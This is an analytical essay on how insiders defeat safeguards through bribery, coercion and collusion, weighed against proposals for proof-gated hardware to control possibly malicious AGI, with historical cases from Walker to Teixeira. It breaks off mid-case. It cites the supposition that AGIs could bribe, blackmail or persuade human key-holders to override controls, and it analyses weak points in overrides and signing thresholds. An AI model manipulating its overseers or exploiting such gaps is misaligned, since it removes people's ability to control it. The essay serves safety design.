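# How Insiders Defeat Technical Safeguards: Evidence on Bribery, Coercion and Collusion

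## Proof-gated systems and the people who can override them

A technical safeguard is a device or program that blocks an action unless set conditions hold. Examples include vault locks, airport baggage scanners, the ciphers on military radio links and the signing keys that release bank payments. People install, run and repair these safeguards, and decide when to make exceptions. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a facility, system or device, including directors, contractors and night guards. Spies, thieves and smugglers who could not break a safeguard have often turned to an insider instead, using money, threats or appeals to shared beliefs.

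That history bears on a recent proposal for controlling powerful AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, head of Beneficial AI Research, called for hardware that carries out an action only after checking a mathematical proof that the action meets a safety specification. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think at least as well as people do, and they assumed that some of it would be malicious or would serve malicious owners. Their proposal relies on the fact that such a system could not prove a false theorem, even if it could out-hack and out-argue its guards.

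Tegmark and Omohundro call the device a provable contract, after the "smart contracts" that run on blockchains. Any machine that works on this principle is a proof-gated system. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move to the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips. The idea has since reached wider research agendas such as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists chains of verification that start at the hardware among the methods worth developing.

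### From specification to actuator

One scenario in the 2023 paper has a terrorist group use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make the DNA and spread the result by drone. Tegmark and Omohundro would put a proof check at every stage, including the DNA synthesiser, a machine that assembles DNA to order. With a fairly simple rule, its cycle might run like this:

1. People write a specification, S, in a formal language. It could require that no stretch of an ordered sequence match an entry on a list of forbidden pathogens.
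2. A customer, or an AI working for the customer, submits an order together with a proof that the order satisfies S.
3. A small program on secure hardware inside the machine checks each step of the proof.
4. If the proof holds, the hardware releases the actuator, here the valves and pumps that build the DNA. If it fails, nothing moves.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can be very hard, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line checker for the proof language Metamath that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People therefore need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the AI or even the proof.

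The machine makes only what S permits, provided the checker is sound and there is no other way to control the pumps. This does not guarantee that S is a good rule. If someone replaces S with a weaker rule, the machine will enforce that rule just as strictly, and every proof it accepts will still be valid.

Sources disagree about how much S can cover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a modest version, in which a synthesiser provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and an ambitious one, in which an AI verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. The ambitious version needs a mathematical model of how molecules cause disease. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay, objects that biology is nowhere near supplying one. This objection is much weaker against the modest version, which relies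 on a list of pathogens.

A provable contract can check cryptographic signatures as well as proofs, so a synthesiser could accept any order that a biosafety committee had signed. This approach needs almost no biology, but the machine would verify only that the right key signed the order. It could not check whether the person holding the key was careful, bribed or frightened.

### Where people remain

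A human override lets authorised people make a safeguard permit what it would otherwise block, or change the safeguard's rules. Proof-gated designs contain several overrides, as well as jobs that give people similar power but are not called overrides.

Tegmark and Omohundro most explicitly reserve the job of writing the specification for humans, with AI helping to catch omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have people decide through collective deliberation how much risk is acceptable. Somebody must still decide the difficult cases. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), someone who had declined to co-author the Dalrymple paper proposed the exercise of specifying a biology laboratory's safety in a way that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, who works on securing DNA synthesis. A workable specification would probably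 exempt approved laboratories, which means somebody would have to approve them.

Other people make and certify the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which a rare instruction charges a capacitor hidden in a chip, which eventually opens a backdoor. They would counter this with provably protected manufacturing and a record of where each chip has been since. A related plan for AI chips, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of the staff needed. It would seal each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce a set of rules on the chip. The second processor does not require a formal proof for every action, but the human jobs around it are much the same. Monitors would watch the chip factories, reviewers would examine the plants that make the key components, and engineers would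 take sample components apart to compare them with the published design.

The next group is the key-holders, insiders whose credential, signature or physical key the safeguard accepts. In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's designs, AI chips run only while they receive a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulator issues the tokens to projects it considers safe, and each project passes them on to its machines. If the tokens expire quickly, the regulator can shut everything down by withholding new ones. But the official who controls the tokens can also keep an unsafe project running by continuing to issue them.

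Rules also change, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable meta-contracts", which constrain how people create or modify other contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such a procedure could work on a chip. The processor counts valid signatures from different authorised parties and installs an update once the count reaches a threshold. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a fixed range might take fewer votes. An update can also change who votes on later updates, so a group that reaches the threshold once could remove all the other voters.

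Maintenance is perhaps the easiest of these jobs to forget. Technicians have to open racks and replace parts, and Petrie and Aarne want access procedures that stop anyone from disguising tampering as a repair. They use the seals from nuclear treaty inspections as a model, but note reports that some of those seals have failed.

### Why designers keep overrides

A designer could in principle fix the rules forever and destroy the keys. Petrie and Aarne consider a limited form of this, a fallback ruleset that nobody can revoke, so that chip owners keep some minimum use of their hardware whatever later rule-makers decide. Its major drawback is that nobody can repair a security flaw in the fallback version without the users' cooperation.

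Even a rule without mistakes goes out of date, as a synthesiser's list of forbidden pathogens does if nobody revises it. Petrie and colleagues expect AI technology to change so quickly that they suggest compulsory updates about every three months. A chip that missed its update would stop working, which would give more power to whoever signs the updates.

Emergencies are another reason to have an override. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would itself be dangerous, so a safety-critical system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. With the synthesiser, the danger could instead come from keeping the restriction in place. During an outbreak of a new virus, a vaccine laboratory might need a fragment of the virus that the specification forbids. Without an exception procedure, the machine would delay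 the vaccine, but a fast procedure would let a few people order dangerous DNA at short notice.

Tamper protection has a similar drawback. Tegmark and Omohundro favour devices that erase their own keys, or even destroy dangerous contents, when sensors detect an intrusion. They concede that an attacker could deliberately trigger this mechanism to disable the device. An operator who has had a few false alarms will want another override to restore service.

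### The warning about manipulation

In discussing nuclear weapons, where military personnel carry out launch rules set down in classified manuals, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AGIs would probably be able to manipulate humans through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They added that "giving small groups of humans too much power makes them targets for attack." They also opposed giving that power to an AGI, and proposed stating in advance the precise conditions for each action and having secure hardware enforce them. As an example of poor security, they mention a report that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros. If the report is right, the people responsible for the safeguard had made it useless.

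Omohundro goes further in a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, arguing that keeping "humans in the loop" to approve an AI's actions as they arise is ineffective and potentially dangerous. People think too slowly, he says, and the role exposes them to blackmail, bribery and coercion. He proposes that humans define the loop instead, by writing contracts, perhaps through bodies such as the US standards agency NIST, for machines to apply.

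This reduces the number of occasions on which a bribe could work, but lets each successful bribe do more damage. A corrupt operator at one synthesiser can pass one bad order, whereas a corrupt majority on the body that maintains the list can let bad orders through at every synthesiser that uses it. There would be fewer such people and others could watch them more closely, so the trade-off may well be worthwhile. Whether the proposal as a whole can withstand human weakness remains contested. Much depends on how often people in trusted positions give in, and the best available evidence on that comes from existing jobs.

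### Insiders, pressure and shared control

*Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines an insider as someone with authorised access who *could* commit or facilitate a malicious act. The definition is based on a person's position, so it includes honest employees. Training slides from the IAEA (2024) say that insiders have access, authority and knowledge, all of which an outsider would have to steal.

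Bribery secures an insider's help with money or another benefit. Coercion secures it with threats, including threats to family or of exposure, so blackmail is a form of coercion. Persuasion needs neither benefits nor threats, because the insider may come to share the attacker's cause or simply believe a lie. A US government definition in Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats*, a paper on nuclear command systems, accordingly covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

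Collusion is two or more people, at least one of them an insider, working together to defeat a safeguard. This includes a guard and the person who bribes him. Designers worry more about two insiders whose job is to check each other, because the usual defence against a single bad insider is to require a second person. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. A more general form, k-of-n approval, requires at least k of n key-holders to approve.

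Raising the threshold k makes it harder to force a bad change through but easier to block a good one. An attacker needs k of the n key-holders to pass a change and n − k + 1 to block one, such as an urgent security patch. With a threshold of five out of seven, an attacker needs five people to pass a change and three to block one. If all seven must approve, a single compromised key-holder can block every repair.

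Shared control also depends on key-holders being corrupted independently of one another. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard engineering result that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². By the same reasoning, two key-holders who each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being corrupt would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of both being corrupt. But key-holders may share an employer, a home town or a grievance, and a single gang can threaten both their families. When one bribe, threat or loyalty reaches several key-holders at once, it is called common-cause compromise. Where it occurs, the chance that both key-holders are corrupt can be much closer to one in a hundred.

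### Four ways to defeat a safeguard

Insiders' methods differ in what they do to the safeguard, and therefore in what might catch them.

An insider can misuse valid access. For example, a member of the biosafety committee might sign an order for a dangerous sequence. The synthesiser would verify the signature, and every component would work as designed. Cleared staff who copy secrets and bank employees who send fraudulent payments under their own log-ins also misuse valid access. Stronger authentication does not prevent this, because the insider's credentials are genuine.

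An insider can also let something past a working checkpoint by looking away or by leading someone round it through a staff entrance. Examples include prison officers who carry in contraband, airport workers who bypass passenger screening and dockers who release smuggled containers. For the synthesiser, the equivalent would be a factory guard who lets a machine leave without its proof checker. The buyer would need only that machine, even if all the others remained secure.

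Altering the device is more serious than corruptly approving an order. One such approval yields one batch of DNA, but an altered machine keeps producing until somebody notices, and its records may look normal throughout. A technician could disconnect the checker during a service visit, or a programmer could plant a flaw before certification, as has happened with lottery machines. A bad update signed by enough key-holders has the same effect, though each signature also misuses valid access.

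Finally, an insider can leave the device alone and falsify the information that reaches it or its inspectors. For example, a front company could register as a vaccine laboratory, or an exporter could describe a restricted machine tool as an ordinary one. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this problem. They note that a single camera's video stream might be hacked, and suggest comparing several sensors for consistency. That works against a faulty or hijacked sensor, but less well against a person who supplies all the paperwork. There are also facts that no sensor on the device can detect. Petrie and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI chip to search for weaknesses in a computer system. The computation is the same whether the user means to repair the weaknesses or exploit them, so the chip's rules would have to depend on what somebody declares.

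## How insiders are recruited: payment, threats and conviction

Criminals and intelligence services have long used persuasion, bribery and threats to get help from people with access, and researchers have tried to count how often each appears among insiders who were caught. People who steal from their employers mostly want money. Spies have more varied reasons, including loyalty to another country. Threats are rare in the records of both groups, although the records probably miss some.

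### RAND's 62 insider crimes

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons plants, sponsored a study of what a hostile employee might do there. Few people had committed crimes at nuclear sites, so *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990) examined ordinary crimes that resembled the ones the department feared. The researchers, at the American research institute RAND, started with two of its older databases, one of anti-nuclear actions and one of sophisticated burglaries and robberies, and added newer cases from the press, published reports and interviews with detectives.

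This gave them 97 crimes. They dropped 22, mainly because the public record had too little detail or the case was unsolved, and telephoned the security managers of the organisations involved in the other 75. They dropped another 13 because the victims would not cooperate. Most of these victims were banks and armoured-car companies, which seemed to fear bad publicity.

Of the 62 remaining crimes, insiders committed 32 with outsiders, 12 only with other insiders, and 18 alone. Financial gain motivated 85% of the insiders who worked with outsiders and 92% of those who conspired with colleagues. It also motivated 12 of the 18 lone insiders, which is 67%, though the published figure is 68%. The other six were angry, emotionally disturbed or hard to classify. One museum's chief of security stole Monet paintings, perhaps so that he could pretend to recover them and be a hero.

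Two of the crimes served violent political groups, the white-supremacist Order and the Puerto Rican separatists Los Macheteros, but even in those cases the insiders expected a personal share of the money. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that a terrorist group could probably get an insider's help simply by paying for it, and they thought this more likely than coercion or slow infiltration. But the payment often came through someone the insider already knew. In 19 of the 32 crimes with outsiders, the participants had a relationship before anyone planned the crime, and four or five insiders, most of them women, acted mainly out of attachment to a partner or relative.

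Guards committed 41% of the crimes against guarded targets. In many cases the security routines looked adequate but nobody followed them properly. Adding guards therefore also adds people whom an attacker can try to recruit. The study has no count of how many guards and other staff worked at these places, so we can't tell from the 41% figure what share of guards are dishonest, or whether guards are more likely than their colleagues to commit these crimes.

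How often insiders conspire matters for any safeguard that relies on two people checking each other. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) puts insider conspiracies at about 10% of the RAND cases, but the correct figure is 12 of 62, or 19%. Another eight crimes, committed with outsiders, also involved more than one insider, so 20 of the 62 crimes, nearly a third, involved at least two insiders.

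Only two of the 12 all-insider groups needed a particular colleague's cooperation, so most were not trying to defeat a two-person rule. The others seem to have wanted company, or what Hoffman and colleagues call "psychological reinforcement". All-insider groups also tended to steal small amounts often. In one case, seven guards who collected coins from a city's parking meters took more than $3 million over two years, and the on-site supervisors were complicit.

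Hoffman and colleagues warned that their results were descriptive, because they had selected the cases and the sample does not represent all conspiracies. They also had to infer motives from newspaper stories and the opinions of security managers. None of the organisations had security equivalent to a nuclear facility's. The percentages therefore describe 62 solved crimes whose victims were willing to talk, and cannot be used to predict which employees are dangerous or how many there are.

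### Why spies differ from thieves

The best data on spies come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the US Department of Defense set up after a run of espionage arrests in 1985. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2008) used the center's database to compare 173 people by when they started spying. She reports in her summary that money was the sole motive for 74% of those who began in the 1980s but only 7% of those who began between 1990 and 2007. Nautilus Institute's paper on nuclear command systems repeats both numbers.

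The 74% and 7% figures are easy to misread because Herbig calculated them only among spies who had a single motive (26 of 35 and 1 of 14). Among all the spies in each period, money was the sole motive for 37% (26 of 70) and 3% (1 of 37). If we add spies who had several motives but cared most about money, the share falls from 67% to 27%, which is still a large drop but smaller than the one from 74% to 7%. The Washington Times (2008) reported Herbig's caution that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend.

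The drop is smaller again in a newer edition, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), which covers 209 people. The table gives the number of people for whom each motive was the only or main one.

| Only or main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| (money and nothing else) | 20 | 26 | 7 |
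| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation, or wanting to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Among people who have spied for a single motive since 1990, 32% (7 of 22) did it for money, calculated by the same method as in 2008. The 2008 figure was 7%, but that was only one person out of 14, so it is weak evidence that bribery has stopped working on people with security clearances.

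Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. Herbig gives three reasons for its rise. Travel and the internet make it easier to keep up foreign ties, more people with such ties hold sensitive jobs, and the 2017 edition counts more kinds of offence, including leaks, economic espionage and export violations. The last reason does not reflect a change in behaviour. The countries receiving the information also changed, since three-quarters of American spies in the 1980s were ultimately supplying the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991.

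Spies who received little or no money may still have been motivated by it. Among recent spies whose payment is known, 68% received nothing, but about half of all the unpaid spies in the database were caught before they could hand anything over, and many of those had hoped to be paid.

Part of the gap between thieves and spies arises because many of the RAND cases come from the 1980s, when money was also the main motive of most spies. The rest probably reflects what each workplace contains. An armoured-car depot holds cash, which is useful to almost anyone, while a defence ministry holds information that is worth most to a foreign government, and a few of the people who handle it sympathise with that government. Discussing their own sample, Hoffman and colleagues similarly said that ideology would probably matter more in a nuclear crime than in a bank robbery. Rates of bribery at banks are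 therefore a poor guide to what would tempt someone who controls a weapon or a pathogen.

A recruiter can appeal to several motives at once. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was gathering information for a contact in the Chinese government, met the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen at a party in 2006. Bergersen wanted a well-paid consulting job after he left government, and Kuo said he was starting a defence firm in Taiwan and needed partners. Kuo bought him meals, took him on trips and paid for his gambling in Las Vegas. Kuo first asked for open material from Bergersen's office, then for restricted and classified documents, and let Bergersen believe everything was going to Taiwan.

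Bergersen had a Top Secret clearance, so the controls on those documents depended on his honesty. The scheme lasted about two years. FBI agents investigating a different Chinese spy found Kuo's name in an address book, bugged his rental cars and arrested Kuo and Bergersen in February 2008. Herbig ranks money first among Bergersen's motives, followed by a wish to please a generous friend and the hope of a better career. Bergersen was also deceived about whom he was helping, and questions about his loyalty to China would not have revealed this.

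Conviction can turn more than one insider at once. In June 1984 the Indian government sent forces against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi began receiving death threats. Her security staff prepared mainly for an attack from outside. Some officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she could not claim to be secular if she removed people from one community. On 31 October two of those guards killed her. As Bunn and Sagan recount, one was a long-serving favourite and the other was new to the job. The guards were a human safeguard, but two key-holders who shared a cause would be just as poor a check on each other.

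### The Northern Bank robbery

Threats can also force unwilling insiders to help. In 2004 a gang allegedly linked to the Provisional Irish Republican Army took about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together, which should have stopped a dishonest manager from robbing it alone. Gang members dressed as police officers went to the homes of two managers, held both men's families hostage, and forced the men to help.

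The vault worked as designed, since both managers were genuine key-holders and both took part. But one gang had threatened both households, which makes this a clear example of common-cause compromise. If the bank had required three managers, the gang would have had to seize a third family. That would have added work and risk, but it would have been much easier than finding three managers willing to steal.

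Prosecutors later charged one of the managers, Chris Ward, with helping willingly, and alleged that the kidnapping of his family was a sham. He denied it and was acquitted in 2008. Hostage-takings are sometimes staged. The RAND cases include a Los Angeles bank teller whose two friends pretended to kidnap him, and a Tennessee bank employee who was found bound and gagged after supplying the robbers with maps, keys and uniforms. A frightened insider and a paid one can look very similar, so whether a crime is recorded as coercion or collusion may depend on what a court can establish years later.

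The low counts of coercion may be misleading, partly because some coerced employees may not be counted as insiders. In Herbig's data, coercion was the main motive for five spies who began before 1980, when foreign services used sexual blackmail or threatened relatives overseas, and for none who began later. Hoffman and colleagues do not list coercion among their insiders' motives, but they defined insider crime as crime that an employee commits against an employer. They might well have counted a manager acting to save his family as a victim.

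Coercion can also be rare but effective. According to Bunn and Sagan, an earlier RAND study of major crimes found that it frequently succeeds. Criminals may prefer bribery because employees who take money have a motive to keep quiet, while threats give them a motive to call the police. If so, coercion should be most common where bribes fail, including in the most carefully vetted jobs, since vetting cannot stop people from wanting to protect their families.

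### Who approaches whom

Most of these cases began when one side approached the other. In a chapter on terrorist threats to nuclear facilities, which the Nautilus Institute summarises, Hegghammer and Daehli distinguish four ways a terrorist group or cause can gain an insider. Each has parallels in ordinary crime.

- Insertion: a group gets one of its members a job in the organisation. In a family version from the RAND cases, an armoured-car supervisor had his son hired under an alias, which hid the son's criminal record, and the two of them robbed one of the company's vehicles at gunpoint.
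- Recruitment: a group approaches somebody who already works there. A crime ring commissioned an employee of a US naval aviation depot to steal aircraft parts, and he took one about every two weeks for several years. The ring sold them to Iran.
- Outreach: the employee goes looking for a group. A guard at an electronics warehouse used underworld contacts to find a gang and invited its leader to take $2.7 million worth of microchips during his shift.
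- Autonomous action: the employee adopts a terrorist cause and acts independently. The 18 lone insiders in the RAND study also acted without accomplices, though mostly for money.

Screening before employment is most useful against insertion, because that is the only case in which the plan exists before the person is hired. The Nautilus Institute's paper suggests that insiders who turn after joining are more common than inserted ones.

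Insiders often initiate the crime themselves. Of the 32 crimes in the RAND data that involved outsiders, the insider proposed the idea in 12 and the outsider in nine, and Hoffman and colleagues could not tell in the other 11. Four of the nine proposals from outsiders came from extremist groups. Of the American spies who began after 1990, 60% volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited about three-fifths of the others, and family or friends recruited the rest. An organisation that watches only for outsiders approaching its staff will therefore miss many of the insiders who help them.

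### Selling access online

Employees who want to sell access can now advertise it on criminal forums and messaging platforms without already knowing any criminals, and people who want to hire insiders advertise there too. Flashpoint, one of the security companies that track these advertisements, counted about 34 unique posts a day between July 2025 and July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* (2026). In July 2026, Flashpoint found 12,653 posts, or 1,132 after removing repeats. About three-quarters of those unique posts came from self-described insiders offering their services.

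A second company, Intel 471, found nearly the opposite. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the company's analysis of 85 records, of which 45 were attempts to recruit insiders, 15 were claims to have inside access or similar abilities, and 12 advertised services that supposedly relied on an employee's privileges. Even if all 27 records in the last two groups came from real insiders, they would make up less than a third of the sample. The two companies may have searched different forums or sorted the posts differently, so the three-quarters figure is best treated as one company's result for one month.

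Both counts come from firms that sell security services. Flashpoint, for instance, advises companies to monitor these forums and use outside threat intelligence, which is what it sells. Its numbers may still be right, but a post does not show that a bribe took place. Some sellers may have no access, and some recruiters may never find anyone. Intel 471's breakdown by industry, in which transport came first with 19 leads, describes only its sample, not how common insider crime is in each industry.

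The adverts are more informative about how the trade works. Recruiters pay brokers and referrers to find suitable staff, and some advertise for people willing to apply for jobs at a target company. Pogorelec reports that they offer a fee for each action, a single payment for data, or a share of the proceeds. The tasks are often routine, such as resetting an account, looking up a customer or rerouting a shipment. Because buyers and sellers may cheat each other, they use or propose escrow, staged payments and proof that the insider can do what the advert promises.

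## Misusing clearances to copy secrets: from the Walker spy ring to Teixeira

Recruiters often want information from insiders, and governments try to restrict their most valuable information to people with security clearances. Officials check a person's background before granting a clearance, which allows access to secrets up to a certain level. The highest level in the United States is Top Secret. Governments further divide the most sensitive material into compartments. Someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval for each compartment, and even then should read only what the job requires.

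Technical safeguards enforce these decisions. Locked rooms and computer permissions keep out people who lack approval, cipher machines protect messages from anyone who intercepts them, and system logs record who opened, printed or copied a file. Only the logs are likely to reveal a cleared employee who misuses valid access to copy a document, and only if the copying leaves a trace and somebody looks for it.

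### The Walker ring and the Navy's key lists

A cipher machine scrambles each message according to a setting called the key. In the 1960s, US Navy ships and shore stations changed their keys daily, following printed key lists from the National Security Agency (NSA). Cryptographers assume that an enemy will eventually capture a machine, so they design it to stay secure as long as the key is secret. Anyone who had both the right machine and the right key list could read the traffic, however well the machine was designed.

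John Walker was a Navy radio specialist with access to these lists. In October 1967 he was a watch officer at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and was short of cash because a bar he had opened was struggling. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he took the following month's settings for a machine called the KL-47, drove to Washington and walked into the Soviet embassy. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, compared the list with NSA papers from another spy and concluded that it was genuine. The KGB paid him about $1 million over almost 20 years, according to FBI Studies (2015).

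In January 1968 Walker delivered a key list for a more modern machine, the KW-7. Later that month North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, with a KW-7 on board, and Soviet experts went to examine what the ship had carried. Many American units relied on the KW-7, so the NSA modified it and kept it in service, assuming that the daily key changes would protect it. This was standard cryptographic reasoning, but it required the keys to be secret, and Walker was selling them. He also sold the Soviets a copy of the manual describing the modifications, Station HYPO reports.

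*Ultra and the Walker Case* compares the Walker spy ring with Britain's reading of German ciphers in the Second World War. Both exposed an adversary's secure communications, but the Soviets needed only one sailor with a photocopier, while the British needed thousands of people and purpose-built machines.

It is less clear how much traffic the Soviets could read. Walker said he mostly supplied old key lists, which the Navy guarded less closely, and that the KGB never pressed him for current ones. The KGB also limited him to about two deliveries a year. USNI News doubts that many commentators believe him. Even if his account is true, an old list would still have let the Soviets decrypt any messages they had recorded from the dates it covered.

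Laura Heath, a US Army major, studied one of the systems he compromised, the broadcasts that carried all operational orders to ships at sea. In her abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, she asks why the system was so defenceless against "one rogue sailor, acting alone". A longer extract in Whitecaps' *Masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005) includes some of her answers: far too many people had access to the keys, several organisations shared responsibility for security and left gaps between them, and the audits could not, even in theory, detect illicit copying. An auditor who counts key lists will notice if one is missing, but not if someone has photographed one and put it back.

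Vetting did not help much either. Walker had passed a psychological evaluation for work around nuclear weapons and had excellent performance reports, but both came before he started spying. Heath describes the Navy's later personnel investigations as cursory and often late. The Navy in effect relied on Walker to supply the papers showing that his clearance had been renewed, and he forged them.

#### Recruits and relatives

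Walker planned to retire from the Navy, so he needed other people's access. He recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow radioman, who was supplying material by the summer of 1975 and later photographed key lists and cipher manuals. Walker's older brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor and owed him money, provided ship repair records. In 1983 Walker brought in his son Michael, a clerk on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, who copied more than 1,500 documents. He had also tried and failed to recruit his daughter Laura, who was in the Army.

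The KGB objected to this expansion. It had warned Walker from the start to tell his family nothing, and at a 1977 meeting in Casablanca one of his handlers denounced Whitworth's recruitment. Each recruit brought new access but could also betray the others. Whitworth nearly did so in 1984, when he wrote anonymously to the FBI offering information and then lost his nerve.

Walker's wife, Barbara, had known about the spying since about 1968, when she found classified documents in a grocery bag and he admitted it. He later took her along when he left packages for the KGB. In November 1984, long after their divorce and at Laura's urging, she told the FBI. She drank vodka during the interview and was evasive about why she had waited, and the agent recommended no follow-up. A month later a supervisor making a routine check of inactive files noticed the report and sent it to the Norfolk office. The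 FBI tapped Walker's telephones and arrested him on 20 May 1985, after he had left 127 documents from the *Nimitz* at a drop site. The ring had lasted more than 17 years, and there is no sign that American counterintelligence knew of it before Barbara Walker came forward.

### Logs and system administrators

Computers made copying faster, but they could also record who had looked at what. In the late 1990s Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, searched the FBI's case database for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to see whether he was under investigation. The database recorded these searches, but nobody was checking, so they aroused no suspicion at the time. The FBI instead pursued an innocent CIA officer, until a former KGB officer sold it a file containing a recording of Hanssen's voice and a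 bag with his fingerprints on it.

System administrators are harder to monitor because their work often requires them to open restricted folders, move large numbers of files and connect storage devices. They may also be able to alter the logs. An administrator who steals files can look much like one making a backup. The people who maintain a proof-gated system's servers and signing equipment could be hard to monitor for the same reasons.

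Edward Snowden worked for contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, for a time as a system administrator. In 2012 and 2013 he copied documents about American surveillance programmes because he thought the public should know about them. The House of Representatives' intelligence committee later put the total at about 1.5 million, though nobody has publicly established how many he gave to journalists. Officials told the New York Times in 2014 that he had used cheap, widely available software to work through the NSA's internal sites automatically. At least once, someone questioned his activity, and he gave an explanation that sounded like routine maintenance.

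Snowden also used other people's access. According to a 2014 NSA memorandum obtained by NBC News, a civilian colleague typed his password at Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, without realising that Snowden could capture it. After Snowden had left for Hong Kong, newspapers began to publish the documents, and he then identified himself as the source. The NSA learned the scale of the loss only after publication had begun.

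In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. The rule was meant to stop any administrator from entering a server room or copying sensitive data to a removable drive alone, so that a theft would require collusion. But the second person has to understand what the first is doing, or a false story about maintenance can still deceive them. The rule also doesn't stop ordinary users from reading and memorising documents. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had carried out only part of its planned reforms.

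Alexander also wanted to replace about 90% of the agency's roughly 1,000 administrators with automated systems. As with Omohundro's proposal, this would leave fewer people to bribe but give each remaining administrator more power.

US prosecutors were still bringing such cases in January 2026, when they charged Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones with unlawfully keeping national defence information. He was a contractor with a Top Secret clearance who had worked as a system engineer and IT specialist since at least 2002. The Department of Justice later announced an indictment that also accuses him of passing the information on.

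### Warnings about Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira was another IT worker, though much more junior. He maintained computer networks for the 102nd Intelligence Wing, a Massachusetts Air National Guard unit on Cape Cod, and held a Top Secret clearance because the networks carried secret material. From early 2022 he shared classified information with an online group on Discord, a chat service, at first by typing it out and later by posting photographs of documents. He was not paid, and seems to have wanted to impress his friends.

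Several of Teixeira's colleagues noticed suspicious behavior. In September 2022 one saw him taking notes from classified intelligence and putting the paper in his pocket. His supervisors told him to stop taking notes. The following month he asked suspiciously detailed questions at an intelligence briefing, and his supervisors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into classified material. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. The supervisors kept memos about these incidents but did not fully report them to the security officials who could have suspended his access.

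The Air Force inspector general found that a few members of Teixeira's unit knew most of what he had been doing and deliberately withheld details, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that the leak might have ended several months earlier if any of them had reported it properly. The unit had also made copying easy. Night-shift staff could be alone for hours, nobody monitored what they printed, and the wing gave IT workers intelligence briefings to help them understand the purpose of their work. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, some of whom lost command positions, according to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023).

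The supervisors' choice is easier to understand given that a report could have ended a young colleague's career over some notes, and they had no way of knowing that he was posting documents online. Bunn and Sagan describe a similar failure before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, in which Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people. Hasan had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years, but removing an officer was slow and burdensome, and all his formal evaluations were positive. Each local unit kept the detailed records and destroyed them when he moved on.

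Teixeira's leak came to light only because other people reposted the documents. According to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*, the documents moved from the closed Discord group to Twitter and other networks, where they spread quickly. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence. The FBI's affidavit cites logs showing that he had opened one of the leaked documents and that he had searched classified systems for the word "leak" on 6 April, the day the first major news reports appeared, probably for the same reason that Hanssen had looked up his own name.

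### When the insider works on the investigation

Peter Williams had even more control over the people who might have caught him. He was an executive and later the general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into phones and computers. It sells them only to the US government and selected allies. It kept its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams's "super user" access let him see all activity, logs and data on that network.

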